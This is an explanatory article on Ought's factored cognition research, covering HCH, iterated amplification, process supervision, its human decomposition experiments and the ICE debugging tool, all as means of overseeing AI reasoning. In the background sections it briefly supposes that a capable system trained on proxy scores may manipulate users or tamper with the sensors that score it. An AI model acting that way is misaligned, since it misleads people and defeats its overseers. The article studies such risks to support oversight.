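# Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer and what hand-written task decompositions showed about overseeing AI reasoning

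## Background: Ought, factored cognition and HCH

Ought was a non-profit research lab in San Francisco. It studied whether people and AI systems can work through hard problems in small pieces, with each piece going to a worker who never sees the whole problem. It called this factored cognition. Between 2018 and 2020 it tested the idea with human participants. Later its engineers wrote programs that take a language model through a task step by step, and built an open-source tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), to run and debug them. In 2023 Ought spun off its product, a research assistant named Elicit, and cut its operations to a minimum.

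This work addressed the AI safety problem of how people can direct and check an AI system on questions whose answers they cannot judge for themselves.

### Answers that nobody can judge

To train a machine learning system, people need some signal of how well it is doing. A program can compute this signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge how well someone else did them. Results could eventually provide the signal, but those of an economic policy take years to appear. Developers therefore tend to use a quick proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction instead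 of their long-term benefit. A capable system trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Paul Christiano, the first author of that paper and a member of Ought's board, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no person can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and give up much of what the system could do for them.

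### HCH and its limited version

Christiano's answer starts from an ideal that nobody could build. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is meant to specify what a person would conclude with practically unlimited help from assistants who think as that person does.

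HCH is easier to picture with limited depth. HCH(0) is the person answering alone. For d ≥ 1, HCH(d) is the same person answering with the option of asking HCH(d − 1) subquestions. As d grows, this sequence approaches full HCH.

Christiano and his co-authors sketch a comparison of two plans for a public transit system, and a trimmed version of it makes a tree of depth 2:

- Which of the two designs is better?
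  - Which design is more useful?
    - Which groups of riders would each design serve well or badly?
    - How many people would use each design, and could it carry them?
  - Which design costs less overall?
    - What would each design cost to build?
    - What would each design cost to maintain?

Seven copies of the person work on this tree. The four at the bottom answer alone; the one with the question about building costs might look up comparable projects and send back two estimates. The copy above it receives those estimates and the maintenance figures, decides how to weigh costs now against costs later, and reports which design is cheaper. The top copy sees two short answers and weighs usefulness against cost. No copy reads everything, and each copy that combines answers makes value judgements.

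If every copy asks b subquestions, a tree of depth d contains 1 + b + b² + … + b^d copies. With b = 2, a tree of depth 2 contains seven copies and a tree of depth 99 contains about 10³⁰.

Iterated amplification, the training proposal in the 2018 paper, is meant to get the benefit of a deep tree without running one. A person receives a question, puts a few subquestions to a model and combines the replies into an answer. The person and model together should do somewhat better than the model alone, so the model is trained to predict their joint answers directly. The person then repeats the process with the improved model. In the first rounds the model replies at random and the person does all the work. The model first learns to answer questions that the person can answer unaided, then questions that the person can answer with that much help, and so on, so each round adds roughly one level to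 the tree. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the process reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any version a developer could run would be an approximation of unknown quality.

### The claim that needed testing

Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to find where an element x ends up after many applications of a permutation σ. The decomposition used the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), which turns one question about 2k steps into two about k steps. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of examples. But that source was an algorithm the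 researchers had written to stand in for the person. They say the experiments do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

The whole proposal rests on an empirical claim that *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an explainer from 2020, calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. It holds that every question can be broken down into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, and that this can continue until a smart person can answer what is left in about 15 minutes. If this fails at some level of difficulty, a person using the model can no longer do better than the model alone, and progress may stop there. Hubinger gives sudden insight as a possible exception, since some hard problems might be solvable only by a flash of intuition that a tree of people cannot reproduce.

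How well decomposition has to work is disputed. Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting the work need not be efficient, so long as it helps at all. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from the group's work. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of a model would not have. This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because colleagues build up years of shared context about a problem, whereas each worker in the tree starts with only what the question contains.

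### Ought's project

Ought made this claim its main research question. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, laid out the plan in a spring 2018 talk, and Ought (2018) published the transcript. Each question gets its own "workspace", where one person can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different person handles each subquestion, and nobody spends more than, say, 15 minutes. The time limit and the isolation are there so that no one can build up a private understanding of the problem that never gets written down. The record therefore contains all the reasoning that passed between workers, and a model could in principle learn from it. When material is too long to paste into a question, such as a whole book, workers pass pointers to it and open only the parts they need.

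Stuhlmüller observed that such a system can run any algorithm, since workers can carry out the steps of a programming language by hand. A failure would therefore mean that people working in short stints could not come up with the right procedure, not that the tree was incapable of executing it. He considered a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook an especially challenging case. By that point, a normal reader has solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts and hunches. Newcomers with 15 minutes each have to replace all of that with something explicit, and he did not claim to know how they could do so.

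The talk left open whether factored cognition can match a single person working over a long time on essentially all important tasks, and whether it can outdo other systematic methods given a large enough tree. In later notes on the talk, he described factored cognition as a research question about how far thinking can be decomposed, and cautioned that even a favourable answer would need further ingredients before it could help anyone train a safe system.

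By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests with single users. It had a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project and was planning trials with about five participants.

Christiano publicly argued for supporting Ought in 2019, when the lab was spending around $1 million a year. He was a donor and board member, so he was not a neutral judge. By then Ought had moved its main effort from producing answers in pieces (factored generation) to judging other people's answers in pieces (factored evaluation). He reasoned that a model trained on a measurable objective behaves, at best, like an expert whose pay depends on that objective. People therefore need to know how to reward experts for work that is too complex for the person paying to assess, and they can study this with human experts long before models are strong enough to replace them. He expected to revise the scheme substantially,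 or perhaps to reject it.

### The 2022 argument for supervising process

In April 2022 Ought published a broader argument, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), which no longer invoked HCH by name. The argument rests on a contrast between two ways of making a system work. In outcome-based training, developers adjust all the parts of a system together until its final results score well. In process supervision, they break the task into steps that make sense to a person and check or train each step directly.

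An outcome-based system for answering questions from the web could be a single network trained to map questions to answers. A process-based one would use separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for that step. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two, and visible components alone do not make a system process-based. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all the components jointly for reward, so that component need not represent the world in any way a person could interpret.

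Ought's argument starts with tasks whose results arrive too late or never, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. Outcome-based training has nothing to learn from in these cases, but a method that relies on sound steps can still be useful. Ought feared that AI would otherwise improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, and lag on the reasoning that people need to manage AI.

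Ought's safety argument is that any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system will find ways to score well that nobody wanted, including tampering with the sensors or institutions that do the scoring. People may avoid this if they understand what each component does and why it should do it well. Ought put this argument under the heading "safety by construction", which is stronger than its claim in the text that such a failure "may" be avoidable.

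Ought's third premise was that both kinds of system tend to become locked in, outcome-based ones more so, because a developer can nearly always improve a score by training the whole system end to end, after which the parts lose their separate meaning. A process-based system might resist this if one of its components reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that blurred the components' roles. This is the weakest step in the argument. A commenter on Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, asked why anyone under strong pressure to raise the outcome score would install that rule. The commenter thought cost was more likely to keep the components separate, since developers can reuse a general-purpose vision module in many products. Ought itself conceded that, on its account, the pull towards process looked much narrower than the pull towards outcomes.

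In 2022, Ought thought it was still undecided whether process-based or end-to-end systems would prevail. Most software still consisted of understandable parts, but end-to-end systems had already beaten structured ones in vision and language. Ought thought good results from process-based feedback might shift researchers' habits. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later reported one such result, though only in mathematics. Ought concluded that people should start developing the know-how immediately, so that process-based systems would be a realistic option once early advanced AI ran into trouble.

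*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) calls factored cognition a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise. It uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. A recipe runs its tree of subtasks every time, so a person overseeing the model can read each step. Iterated amplification uses the tree only to produce training data and then discards it, and the trained model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

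### What has to be true

Ought's recipes are very different from HCH. They are shallow, language models do the work, and a programmer fixes the steps in advance. But they apply the same idea to real tasks, so they are relevant to the five conditions that must hold for this kind of oversight to succeed.

1. The task splits. Workers who see only their own piece can produce answers that, taken together, settle the original question. Problems that depend on slowly acquired understanding, like the one from the textbook, are the obvious threat.

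2. Someone can check the pieces. A step that is small but still impossible to judge leaves the overseer where the particle accelerator did.

3. Errors stay bounded. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues accuracy slipped a little with each added level, since a correct answer needed several correct answers below it. Suppose that every answer needs three correct subanswers, that the bottom answers are right 95% of the time, independently of one another, and that nobody slips in combining them. One level up the success rate is 86%, and two levels up it is 63%. A tree needs some way to catch or outvote mistakes.

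4. Someone can find the decomposition. A good one may exist that the person in charge is not clever enough to think of, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* notes. Stuhlmüller's suggestion was to hand this problem to the tree as well, by asking which approach to take before taking it. Ought likewise allowed that either the designer or the system itself could do the splitting.

5. The cost is bearable. In an exponentially large tree, Ought warned, automating even 90% of the individual actions does not help enough, and a model has to replace whole branches. A recipe's tree is small enough to run in full, so its costs are more ordinary: the model calls on every run, and the hours that engineers spend writing the steps and finding out why they fail.

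## Experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2020

Ought began its group trials with factored generation (producing answers in pieces) and ran two series in late 2018. In one, participants worked through a tree of subquestions, as in HCH. In the other, they took turns on a shared document. Ought's December 2018 update called both series exploratory. Ought wanted to learn how to run such experiments and to get groups to solve simple problems reliably. It expected this stage to last months, possibly much longer, before it could collect substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

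### Reading questions in Mosaic

Mosaic, the web app for the first series, implemented Stuhlmüller's workspaces and showed each participant one at a time. A scheduler kept participants from sharing a workspace, spread effort evenly over the top-level questions and held each question back until its subquestions had answers. Ought had first planned for human managers to assign the work, but they found this harder than Ought had expected.

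Over two months Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants worked for about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. All but the last session had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

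One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer a question of this kind. Dividing the same question among workers took at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. A lone reader can keep the passage in mind while comparing the possible answers, but each worker in a tree has to understand what a stranger is asking, choose which parts of the text to open, write subquestions that make sense out of context, and interpret the replies. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted within the hour, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

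The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, which Ought suspected made the task harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting characters instead, for example by capping each workspace's input and output at 400 characters. Factored cognition is a claim about how little context a worker needs, and a character limit restricts context directly while leaving the worker time to think.

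Ought also changed the experiments to deal with the size of the trees. Participants were spending much of their time on subquestions that decomposition could obviously answer, which taught Ought little. Ought therefore introduced "oracles", participants with full background knowledge and no limits, who answered the least informative subquestions directly and left the doubtful ones to everyone else. This makes a session practical, but somebody has to judge which branches are easy, and the trial no longer tests that judgement.

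Participants also lacked shared conventions, such as whether to use up or hand back the time left in a subtree's budget. Over several sessions they collected proposed norms in a document, but they did not yet consistently endorse and follow them. Ought had learned from its earlier internal trials that it needed a mostly fixed group of people, because a one-off crowd could not build up skill at decomposing questions.

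Ought was reluctant to draw any conclusion about the hypothesis itself. When pressed, it called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But they had needed practice on this kind of problem even to do as well as they did, and Ought thought the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty of factored cognition.

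Meanwhile, Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, put into practice Stuhlmüller's point that such a tree can run any algorithm. He built a separate command-line prototype, Affable, which stores what a person does in a workspace and repeats it when the same situation recurs. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. After he worked through two small examples by answering questions, Affable could evaluate every later expression from the stored actions, without a person. The people in Mosaic had no existing algorithm of this kind to follow for reading comprehension.

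### Ten-minute turns in Relay

The second series did not use the tree. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, built a simpler app called Relay, in which each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it and their notes to the next person. Ought did not require participants to break the problem down in any particular way, because it wanted to see which strategies they would come up with themselves. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones was to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Participants shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code.

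Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts at 40 problems, which came to about 47 hours of work. Participants solved four of the problems.

That is a poor result, but several things other than decomposition could explain it. Participants varied widely in their skill at such puzzles, and some could not have solved them even with unlimited time and no handovers. Most were also new to the format. People usually needed several attempts to learn that the group does better when each player makes a small contribution and prepares the work for the next player than when each tries to get as far as possible. Participants were also mostly strangers and had no way of knowing whether the code they inherited was sound, which sometimes it wasn't. The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed with a one-line bug that was still in the code when the last player took over.

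Many chains were also short. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, while a single competent player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 problems received four turns or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes each. A lone programmer might also have failed to solve some of the unsolved problems in the same time. To tell these explanations apart, Ought would have needed players of known ability to work on the same problems both alone and in relay, and it made no rigorous comparison of that kind.

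The trials did yield some practical advice. Ought found it helpful when players spent part of their turn restating the problem more simply for the next player, wrote tests for each subproblem, and kept a task list that marked good next steps. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. The same player did well on a problem about prime numbers, where an earlier participant had left the task of writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which required no understanding of the larger problem. Handovers therefore worked when someone had already found a piece that could stand alone, but players could not yet find such pieces reliably. Ought thought it had learned nothing substantial about which decomposition strategies were most promising.

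### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant might be asked to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. If that decision is too much work for one person, the participant splits it up.

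In its next update, from October 2019, Ought gave four reasons. If experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use their ability instead of rebuilding it from small pieces. The same applies to machine learning systems trained end to end, provided that someone can evaluate their output. Evaluating an answer is also often easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes far less effort than solving it.

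The third reason came out of the Mosaic sessions. Factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interestingly complex task, and oracles helped only if someone chose well which branches to expand. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a case where decomposition fails. This setup, with one party answering and another looking for weaknesses, is close to factored evaluation.

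The last reason for the switch concerns training. A tree that generates an answer gives a model an example to imitate, but if the model cannot imitate it exactly, developers need a way to tell harmless departures from serious ones. Judgements about which of two answers is better provide this, because they can serve as a reward. The switch therefore corresponds to changing how iterated amplification would train its model, from imitation to reinforcement learning.

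The switch to factored evaluation also changed what the experiments could show. Factored generation tests whether people with little context can do a hard task. Factored evaluation assumes that somebody else can do it, and tests whether people with little context can tell good work from bad, which is closer to the problem of the particle accelerator. The switch is also in tension with Ought's 2022 argument for supervising process, which treated reliance on systems trained end to end as a danger. In 2019 Ought accepted such a system as the expert, so long as people could judge its output.

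### A judge and two experts

Ought set up the new experiments as a game about reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to answer a question about a review, such as what the reviewer thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters of it. Two experts who have read the whole review each propose an answer. One expert is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The app guarantees the wording and position of every quotation, so neither expert can lie about what the text says at a given place. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing between the answers.

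Each question starts a new round. For example, a reviewer might admire an album's sound but find the songs forgettable. The malicious expert claims that the reviewer loved the album and quotes a sentence praising the production. The judge asks whether the reviewer criticises the songwriting, and the experts again give opposite answers. A second judge, who has not seen the first judge's work, must decide which answer is honest and may ask further questions. The questioning ends when judges can choose without asking anything more, and their verdicts then go back up the tree.

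If the honest expert won consistently, even against a strong opponent with many advantages, people could in principle use this method to supervise experts who know far more than they do. Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown this. By then more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, so a shortage of labour was a less likely explanation for the lack of success than it had been in Relay.

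One problem was that participants did not find good strategies just by playing. Ought had assumed that, with clear rules and feedback, they would discover which questions a judge should ask. Many of the tactics they found depended on details of the rules or quirks of album reviews, and Ought needed strategies that would also work on other subjects. Its own staff found the task hard too. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategies for long periods.

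Ought had collected several candidate approaches by then. In one, the judge would split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. In another, the judge would ask both experts how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it might mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the answers and then following that procedure, a version of Stuhlmüller's idea of using the tree itself to choose the approach. Another proposal required the experts to write out a complete argument for each answer in advance, in a standard hierarchical format, which a judge would then check. Ought thought none of these was sufficient alone.

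Simple mistakes were another obstacle. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or clicked on the wrong answer, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and have them vote. Voting can't correct a mistake that most people make, but it helps a good deal when people err independently. If each person is wrong 15% of the time, a majority of three is then wrong about 6% of the time.

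The switch also did not solve the problem of size, which had been one of the reasons for making it. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on a single tree for over two months, asking 42 subquestions and completing 195 assignments without reaching a verdict on the original question. If every judge uses all six questions, a tree two levels deep already contains 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions, and a third level adds 216.

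An unfinished tree provides no evidence about whether a strategy leads to the right answer, so Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The experts agree on one path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. The work then grows with the depth of the tree instead of multiplying at each level. Ought also decided to design strategies in house and test them in small stages, starting with single-layer trees. Meanwhile, it tried to teach GPT-2, an early language model, to write decompositions.

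### The film-review experiment

The last human experiment that Ought published in detail, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), followed this more modular plan. Instead of a live game, it used complete arguments that experts had written in advance, and each participant judged one step without seeing the others.

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim, whether it was true or not, and a second expert picked out quotations from the review to undermine that case. Ought called the result a claim tree and tested three depths:

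- Depth 0 contained only the root claim.
- Depth 1 added quotations for and against it.
- Depth 2 placed subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, with rebutting quotations at each step.

At depth 2, some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. No judge saw the review. Each judge saw only part of the argument, which is the main difference from debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who usually reads the whole exchange.

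At least four people judged each step. To combine their answers, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if 17.5% is above the threshold. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges the most weight. For whole trees, Ought used a weakest-link rule: a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes.

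The rule reflects Ought's main concern, which was to avoid accepting false claims. Ought therefore looked first at precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and then at recall, the share of true claims that the method accepts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

Ought made 51 trees and restricted its main analysis to the 49 in which every step had enough judgements. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements, including 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. Participants who saw only the root claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, and when Ought made them choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. Any success at greater depths therefore had to come from the arguments.

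The table gives the results. For the first three rows, Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. The other rows apply different settings to the same depth-2 judgements.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
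| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best row for depth 2 rests on only a few accepted claims. The method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, and rejected the remaining 14 true claims. One more mistaken acceptance would have lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.83. Fitting can also produce high precision when judges have little to go on. At depth 0, judges had only the claim, but precision was 1.0 because the fitted settings accepted two claims and both happened to be true. Depth 2 accepted just one more true claim than depth 1 did, and Ought said that its results did not establish a difference between them. The two shallower rows also cover all 51 trees, while the depth-2 rows cover 49.

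A more ordinary setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, gave an accuracy of 0.59. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The fitted setting did better by taking almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step. This suited the data because most judges were too trusting, with average estimates above 50% even for most of the false claims the experts had made up. But Ought had not fixed the number of judges per step, and the lowest of ten estimates tends to be lower than the lowest of four, so the same threshold could be stricter for some steps than for others.

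One result suggests a real signal that does not depend on the best setting. Ought found nine trees for false claims, and one for a true claim, with at least one step whose 25th-percentile estimate fell below 25%. Judges who saw only a fragment could sometimes find where a bad argument broke down. They also disagreed widely about the same step, so a small change in how Ought combined their estimates had a large effect on the outcome.

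The number of steps in each tree partly explains the low recall. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges passed each sound step 81% of the time, independently of the others, they would accept a true claim with a tree of that size about 42% of the time, which is the recall Ought obtained. This is only a rough account, because real steps are not independent and some true claims had badly built trees. But it shows that under the weakest-link rule, larger trees, which Ought hoped would improve performance, make judges more likely to reject a true claim unless the individual steps become much easier to judge.

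### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined each error the method made with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It listed nine false claims that the method accepted, although the precision it reported for this setting implies eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no support, and in eight, individual steps were too complex.

One root claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other calling the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these words will reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as the full text makes clear, for instance by mentioning that one is a college graduate.

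Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. Then P(S | q) is above 0.6, while P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. The honest side has to rebut S with a 200-character quotation from the review. Sometimes a slightly longer quotation would be enough. In other cases the evidence is scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation contains it.

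The task in this example may still be possible to split, because the expert who wrote the rebuttal could only use quotations. The expert was not allowed to say "these people are adults" and support that with the line about the college graduate. Ought proposed allowing this in future, with rebuttals that make claims and include their own evidence. The restriction to quotations also made it hard to point out gaps in an argument. One tree argued that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world after China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims never supported the point about politics, but no sentence in the review could be quoted to point this out.

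These were also errors that voting would not have removed, since several judges of the same step tended to miss the same gap.

The method wrongly rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of these, and better quality control might have prevented them. In six trees the evidence was indirect. A critic may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes in a paragraph that never praises it, and no single sentence has the effect of the whole. Ought expected larger trees to help here too. Indirect evidence is a more serious difficulty for factored cognition than a restriction on rebuttals, because the meaning comes from reading the sentences together, which the method prevents.

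Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. The experts who wrote the claims were its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results may be weak evidence about harder inferences. Some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for those at depth 1, yet the deeper trees still showed no clear advantage. The instructions changed slightly during data collection. Because the pool of participants was small, many people judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgements from those who said that earlier steps had influenced them.

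### Whether small groups can test HCH

Ought had intended to show next that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, but no such result followed. The film-review experiments remained the most precise evidence from its work with human participants. Evans (2020) had presented the experiments in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as a way to learn how viable iterated amplification, debate and related approaches are. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI alignment discussions, later commented under the post that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive", and asked what had happened to the further ones Ought had talked about.

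Some critics treated the results, particularly Relay's, as conclusive. They argued that anyone who has worked in a company would have expected them. Colleagues on a difficult design project constantly explain things to one another and develop overlapping understandings of the whole, because the best solution to a problem in one part is often in another. The critics thought that replacing ten such people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project. They took the experiments as confirmation that people are bad at dividing up hard thinking, and expected a larger tree of tasks to add more bureaucracy.

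Defenders of iterated amplification replied that a handful of people in short sessions were not a fair test of HCH. Before the first Relay game, one of them had predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless on a hard problem, with a slowdown of more than fifty times, but had remained optimistic about HCH. A tree of 10³⁰ workers could use methods that make no sense for ten people, including something close to brute-force search. Ought had also picked tasks hard enough that success would have supported a case for safety, so failure on them does not rule out the approach.

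If the point about scale means that no experiment people can run would count against HCH, then confidence in HCH has to come from theory. Critics see no reason why an organisation that works badly at a small size should work well at an enormous one. The argument also does not defend oversight at a practical scale, where the proposal is a small tree. At that scale, it matters a great deal that splitting a reading question made answering it twelve times slower and that judges disagreed about arguments of five steps or fewer.

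Better controls would have made the small trials more informative, whether the results were good or bad. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on later work, describes a study that hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judge had not read. The debaters could use verified quotations, as in Ought's game. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. A judge who guesses scores 50% in both, so the comparison isolates what the opposing expert adds. Ought reported no such comparison for its judge-and-experts game, so even a good score would not have shown whether the judge needed the second expert.

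The defenders' most practical argument was that developers can prepare language models more thoroughly than Ought could prepare its participants. The participants had to learn a protocol, agree on norms and find decompositions while being timed, and every newcomer had to learn it all from the start. When copies of one language model do the work, a developer can spend weeks on a single protocol and then use it at every node of every tree. The critics accepted that this was a real difference from human organisations.

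## How ICE works and how a recipe is written

Ought's engineers did this kind of preparation in the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). ICE consists of a Python library for writing programs that call a language model many times and a viewer that displays each call in a web browser. Its public code repository dates from September 2022. When Ought announced ICE that October, it said the purpose was to advance process-based supervision and that its engineers were already using the tool in their work on Elicit. The *Factored Cognition Primer* by Stuhlmüller and colleagues, a tutorial released with ICE, starts with a single model call and works up to trees of subquestions.

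### Recipes, agents and modes

A recipe in ICE is an ordinary Python program, so a developer can arrange the subtasks with loops, conditions and calls to other recipes. To get a judgement or a piece of text, the program sends a prompt to an "agent". The agent does one small task of a fixed type: it completes a text, picks from a list of options or gives a score. It receives only the prompt, not the recipe, and a model agent keeps no memory between subtasks.

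A simple recipe in the Primer answers questions about research papers. The program splits a paper into paragraphs and has the model judge whether each one answers the question. ICE returns the probability of "Yes" instead of just the word, so the program can rank the paragraphs. The program then puts the top three into a new prompt with the question, and the model writes the answer.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues ran this on a paper about a trial that gave antibiotics to preschool children in sub-Saharan Africa, with the question "What was the study population?" The opening paragraph scored 0.02, and the highest score they print was 0.47. The final answer gave the children's ages as 1 to 59 months and broke off after "weighed at least 38". The developer writes the entire decomposition, and the model never chooses the next step.

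Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), the tool's documentation, defines a recipe as a set of steps that should produce a good overall answer if a person did each one well in isolation. The definition doesn't mention language models, and the documentation calls a step a "workspace", as in Ought's experiments with human participants.

Because the definition does not depend on who does the work, a person or a model can run the same recipe. The developer chooses a mode when starting the program and does not have to change the code:

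- In machine mode, the default, a language model does every subtask. In 2022 this was usually GPT-3.
- In human mode, ICE shows each prompt to the user, who types the answer at the command line.
- In augmented mode, the user sees the model's answer and can keep or replace it.

The developer can also assign a particular agent to one type of subtask, though some agents cannot handle every type.

Human mode could in principle show whether a bad answer comes from the decomposition or the model. The decomposition is at fault if a careful person follows the steps and still gets a bad answer, and the model is at fault if the person succeeds where it fails. But this is a weaker test than the Mosaic sessions, in which a scheduler gave each workspace to a different participant. In ICE, one user answers all the prompts and remembers the earlier ones. Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that ICE's agents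 carry no hidden state, except for humans. A person's success in human mode therefore does not show that the steps work for someone who sees only one of them.

### What ICE records

Ought built a debugger partly to help process supervision stay competitive with outcome-based training. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) argued in *Iterated Decomposition* that process supervision was ahead at the time only because models were weak, so complex tasks took several calls. They expected that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". One practical obstacle was finding mistakes, since a program may make hundreds or thousands of model calls to produce one answer, and if that answer is wrong, the mistake could be in any of them.

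ICE deals with this by recording function calls. Python programmers mark a function as asynchronous when it may have to wait for something, such as a reply from a model on a distant server, so that the program can start other calls in the meantime. Functions that call a language model are normally asynchronous, so ICE uses the marking to decide what to record. For each recorded call, it saves the inputs, the output and any intermediate values the developer has chosen to keep. It automatically records the main asynchronous functions in the recipe's own file, and the developer can add others with a one-line label.

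ICE does not record ordinary functions, on the assumption that they are simple and fast. This keeps the trace short but leaves gaps. If an ordinary function cuts off the end of a paragraph before the model receives it, the trace has no entry for the cut, and the developer has to notice that the text is missing from the next prompt.

The viewer shows the record in three ways. A tree lists the function calls in the order they ran, and the developer can expand any branch. A table puts many calls side by side, such as all the calls that judged a paragraph, so the developer can sort and filter them. A detail pane shows the inputs, output, saved values and source code of a selected call.

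Ought's *ICE UI guide* (2023) explains how to navigate a large trace. A menu lists every function with the number of times it ran. When the developer picks one, the viewer outlines all its calls in yellow, and it can hide everything except those calls and the ones directly above and below them in the tree.

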